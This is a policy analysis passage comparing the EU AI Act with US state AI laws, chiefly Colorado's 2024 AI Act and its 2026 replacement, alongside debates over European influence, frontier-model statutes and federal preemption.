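Companies have held AI products back from Europe, but usually for more than one reason. ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) notes that Meta kept its latest model out of the EU that year, citing regulation. In an open letter that Roucher quotes in *Draghi report*, Meta blamed data protection authorities for "huge uncertainty" about which data it could use for training, which is a complaint about the GDPR. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it postponed its AI features in the EU in 2024.

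OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or the United Kingdom until the end of February 2025. The AI Act may have contributed to the delay in the EU, but it can hardly explain the same delay in the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent law.

Meyers thinks technology companies have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe "at least in part because of the AI Act", but he doesn't count the cases or estimate how long the delays lasted. He expects most AI uses to face few obligations, and thinks factors other than regulation matter much more for Europe's weak growth.

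### The American comparison

Chilson's warning depends on the United States having a lighter system to protect. In his April 2025 testimony, he praised the Trump administration for moving the debate from fear to opportunity. In June 2026, the same administration used export controls, not an AI statute, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 article in Lawfare describes the government's new arrangements for advanced models as a "de facto" licensing system.

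Some Europeans now present legal predictability as an advantage of their approach. The Commission, too, can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But a published law sets out when it may do so, and the company normally has a right to be heard first.

The advantage has limits. Meyers points out that the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list and change the criteria for systemic risk. A company could design a product to stay out of the high-risk tier, and the Commission could later add that product's use to the list. The EU's last-minute postponement of the high-risk duties also put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage.

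The export-control order weakens the contrast Chilson draws between the two systems, at least for developers of the most powerful models, who may now have more to fear from a sudden decision in Washington than from one in Brussels. It doesn't make his advice wrong, because such an order is not the light-touch policy he recommends. In the same testimony, he asked Congress to create a "right to compute" that would restrict government action against computing resources. A small American company that sells hiring software faces no comparable risk from the federal government, and its European counterpart still has to budget for a quality management system by December 2027.

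## Colorado's law and the claim that states import European rules

Chilson's main complaint about Colorado is that its AI law was unworkable and that other states were about to repeat the mistake. In March 2025, Chilson and Smith wrote that Colorado had passed a "comprehensive" AI regulation "that no one knows how to implement". They counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures at the end of February 2025 and expected over 1,000 by the end of the sessions. The forecast was right, since *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) puts the 2025 total at over 1,200 bills, of which states enacted almost 150. But these totals include bills on subjects ranging from deepfakes to government purchasing, so they are little help in judging how many states were following Colorado or Europe.

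The only link to Europe in the AI part of that comment is a footnote to Chilson's 2022 paper with Thierer, in which they told American lawmakers to avoid the EU's approach. His later warnings are about rules spreading from one state to the others. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, he compares a state law to a laboratory experiment: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His example is California's privacy agency, whose rules on automated decisions he thinks force companies to redesign products nationwide. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026), he warns that if states impose different duties on the developers of the most advanced models, "the most restrictive state's rules could become the de facto national standard". This is the Brussels effect within the United States, with a state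 in the EU's role, though he does not use the term.

Chilson's allies are more explicit about Europe. In his testimony at the "AI at a Crossroads" hearing, Adam Thierer asked Congress to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, made the most detailed case in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in February 2025. He listed ten states considering bills much like Colorado's and called it "a fact" that these bills imported major parts of the EU AI Act.

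### How similar the two laws were

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment of, or impact on, a protected group. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about someone's job, loan or home. Before the act took effect, the General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

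| | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Let people understand and challenge decisions |
| Uses covered | Annex III list, including policing and migration, plus AI in regulated products | Education, jobs, lending, insurance, health care, housing, legal services, essential government services | Nearly the same, without legal services |
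| Developer's duties | Risk management, data checks, conformity assessment, registration | Reasonable care, documents for customers, public statement, reports of discrimination | Documents for customers, notice of important updates |
| Deployer's duties | Follow instructions, oversee the system, keep logs, inform people | Reasonable care, risk management programme, notices, appeals | Notices, explanations, correction of data, human review |
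| Impact assessment by deployer | Mainly public bodies, credit scoring, life and health insurance | Every year, with an exemption for many small deployers | None |
| General-purpose models | Separate chapter | No separate duties | No separate duties |
| Enforcement | National authorities and the AI Office | State attorney general only | State attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

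A company making software that sorts CVs would have faced lighter requirements in Colorado than in the EU. It would not have needed a conformity assessment, a quality management system or an entry in a government database. But it would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its software had probably discriminated against someone.

An employer using the tool would have had more to do in Colorado than in the EU. A company with 50 or more employees needed its own risk management programme and a new impact assessment every year. It also had to give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. In the EU, risk management is the provider's job, and most private employers do not have to do the Act's impact assessment. Ball writes that EU deployers of high-risk systems must do both, which overstates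 how similar the two laws are.

Chilson's evidence from the wording is stronger. He shows that Virginia's bill and the EU Act exempt the same four kinds of system from the high-risk category in nearly the same words. Colorado's signed law has two of these exemptions, one for a system meant to "perform a narrow procedural task" and one for a system meant to "detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" without replacing human judgement. Two legislatures are unlikely to have written that second phrase independently. Colorado's bill as first introduced also gave developers of general-purpose models duties found in the EU Act, including a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

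Some of the other similarities are weaker evidence. Colorado defined AI almost the same way the EU does, but both definitions closely follow one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* adds that the EU excludes systems with no autonomy, while the state definitions do not.

### European advice and American civil rights law

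Colorado's legislators did look to Europe. *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* (Miller, 2024), an article for the news service MLex, quotes the law's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, as saying that the goal was always "the EU is doing it, so we can do it". The law came out of a working group of legislators from many states, which heard several presentations from EU officials and wanted state rules to be compatible with Europe's. Rodriguez may have meant that if 27 countries could regulate AI, one state could too, and not that he copied the text. But his remark and the shared wording together make European influence very hard to deny.

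Ball blames the Future of Privacy Forum, the nonprofit that convened the working group, and accuses it of helping to export European technology rules to American states. The forum denies involvement in the bills. EU officials were open about their own efforts. Gerard de Graaf, the EU's envoy to Silicon Valley, told MLex that he was advising California on three proposals that would cover about 80% of what the EU Act regulates. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one, and the legislature did not pass the other two.

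Europe had also influenced Colorado earlier through privacy law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how elements of the GDPR spread to privacy laws in Asia and the Americas. The Colorado AI Act refers to the right in the state's privacy law to opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", a phrase that closely follows the GDPR.

The Colorado law's purpose was more American. Its ban on both unlawful "treatment" and unlawful "impact" reflects the distinction in US civil rights law between treating people differently because of their race or sex and using a rule that mentions neither but hurts one group more. Its exemption for private clubs cites the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Violations counted as deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection law, and companies could defend themselves partly by following a risk framework from NIST, the US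 standards agency. Members of Congress had proposed impact assessments for automated decisions in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and Colorado had passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms in 2021.

The claim that Colorado copied European rules is therefore about half right. Colorado took the law's risk-based structure and some of its sentences from Europe, but its purpose and enforcement methods from American law. Ball partly concedes this when he describes the bills as EU policy with "American center-left quirks". Yet his cost estimate assumes that Colorado's duties cost as much as the EU's, although the state left out the quality management system that made up most of the European cost. The estimate also applies the European study's 17% to any company's spending on AI, which repeats the mistake CEPS had corrected in Mueller's work.

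### From the governor's doubts to a new law

Governor Jared Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed the law in May 2024 but asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. In a statement quoted in AEI's *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, he said he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on the industry. A state task force spent months on the problem, but by early 2025, according to Ball, its members had agreed only on fairly minor changes. They could not agree on what made an AI system a "substantial factor" in a decision, or on how much care companies should owe the public.

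Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. He cited existing legal protections and the risk to jobs and investment, according to R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret*, which also reports that Texas and Connecticut scaled back their proposals. In August 2025, Colorado delayed its law's start from February to 30 June 2026. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and singled out Colorado's as going too far, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025).

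xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, then sued to block the law, and the Justice Department intervened against the state. On 27 April 2026, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), a federal court granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement. Four days later, Rodriguez and his colleagues introduced a replacement. The votes, recorded in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the xAI case, still pending in May, could delay them.

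The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments. A company that uses software to help reject a job applicant must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The law excludes routine scheduling and "classroom personalization" unless they affect access to education or a job. The maths teacher with the quiz tool and the electrician with the staff planner might both have to follow the EU's high-risk rules, but they would probably have no duties under Colorado's law.

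The new law is broader in one respect, because it covers any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to help make decisions about a person, whether or not it is AI. Chilson objected to broad definitions in Biden's executive order and might object to this one too. But a program can discriminate without machine learning. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser's *Prepared remarks* (2025) mention a federal case against Citigroup, which had broken credit discrimination law with tools that were not AI.

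### Failed model or self-correction?

Critics of the 2024 law see its repeal as proof that the model failed. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cites a report from the state chamber of commerce's foundation that the law helped start an exodus of technology companies. It also cites an estimate that the law put $5.5 billion of the state's GDP (around 1%) and 30,000 jobs at risk. The law never took effect, so the estimate is a forecast of its effects. Companies may have changed their plans in anticipation, but a business lobby's report is weak evidence of how many did.

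The repeal is better evidence of failure than these figures. The law's sponsor gave up its central requirements, and hardly anyone in either party voted to keep them. It is less clear that the European model failed, because the task force got stuck on "substantial factor" and the duty of care, which are typical of American liability law and have no direct equivalent in the EU Act's high-risk rules. Colorado also dropped its requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, which do resemble European rules. The EU kept its versions of these but postponed them two months after the repeal because the standards were not ready.

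On the other reading, a state passed a bad law and fixed it before anyone had to obey it. Federalism worked as it should, without Congress overriding state law. The federal government did apply pressure, and Dunne credits Trump's executive order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. But the order came too late to explain much of this. Polis had asked for changes 19 months before it was issued, Colorado had already postponed its law, and Texas had enacted its narrower version in June 2025. The lawsuit and the threat to federal funding probably made Colorado act sooner, and may have made the final law weaker.

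The self-correction reading seems better, but Chilson still has a reasonable complaint. For two years, companies did not know which rules they would face, and those that prepared early wasted money. Colorado also kept special rules for automated decisions, while he wanted it to rely on existing law alone.

### Frontier models and watermarks

While Colorado retreated, other states regulated the developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. California's SB 53 (2025) requires them to disclose their safety practices. New York's RAISE Act adds an oversight office and incident-reporting rules, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent safety audits. Dunne thinks the three laws form "an intentionally coordinated set" that moves American regulation towards something comparable to the EU AI Act.

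State laws that single out AI models by training compute are best compared with the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which do the same. Both require developers to manage severe risks and report serious incidents. But California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, and it comes from Biden's 2023 executive order, which preceded the final agreement on the EU Act. The states thus had an American source for the idea. Illinois also requires an outside audit, which the EU Act generally does not. The evidence of copying is therefore much weaker for these laws than for Colorado's.

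These laws also complicate Chilson's warning about a patchwork. Dunne finds that they share their scope, definitions and core obligations, so a developer can largely comply with them through one programme. Both think companies will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere, but Dunne is much less worried about it. Chilson objects that a few legislatures would then be governing the whole country without "any democratic mandate", and this objection applies whether or not their laws match.

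European rules can also affect Americans without any state passing a law. Anthropic's text watermark is the clearest recent example, although the company apparently chose to go beyond what the law requires, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to European rules. Connecticut has adopted its own rule on marking AI-generated content. *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the rule applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Its definition closely matches one in a 2024 California law, so Connecticut probably did not take the rule from the EU.

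### Chilson's case for federal preemption

Chilson's remedy is federal preemption. In April 2026, he supported a four-page White House framework for a national AI law, arguing that a model trained in one state is used in every state and that no company can build products for "fifty different legal regimes". He stressed that the framework would not give AI companies immunity. States could still enforce general laws, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI, but they could not impose new duties on developers for what other people do with their models.

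A year earlier, he and Smith had also proposed ways to act without Congress. The president could make some federal funds depend on a state's AI rules and exempt federal contractors from state laws that hindered them. The attorney general could support private lawsuits based on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to burden trade with other states. The executive order of December 2025 did threaten states' funding, and the Justice Department joined a private company's suit against Colorado. Commerce clause challenges had become harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it affected farmers across the country.

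Polis agrees with part of this. In Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*, his office says he backs preempting state law for several years to give Congress time to write a national one.

The usual reply is that states act because Congress does not. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), Sanders and Schneier ask why anyone would restrain the states when Congress seems unable to pass meaningful consumer protections. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The reply works well against a moratorium, which would leave a regulatory gap for years, but less well against Chilson's April 2026 position, since he wants preemption to come with federal rules on matters such as child safety and fraud. Under his approach, though, the states'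 laws would disappear only if Congress could agree on those rules.

Preemption might also produce rules that Chilson dislikes. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill in the House that would override other state AI laws and apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois nationwide. Dunne compares the bill to EU product safety law and finds it stricter in one way, because it requires outside assessment where the EU often accepts a company's own declaration. A federal statute that only displaces state law also would not stop American companies from applying European rules at home.

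The dispute was still open at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that some members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed" regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch.
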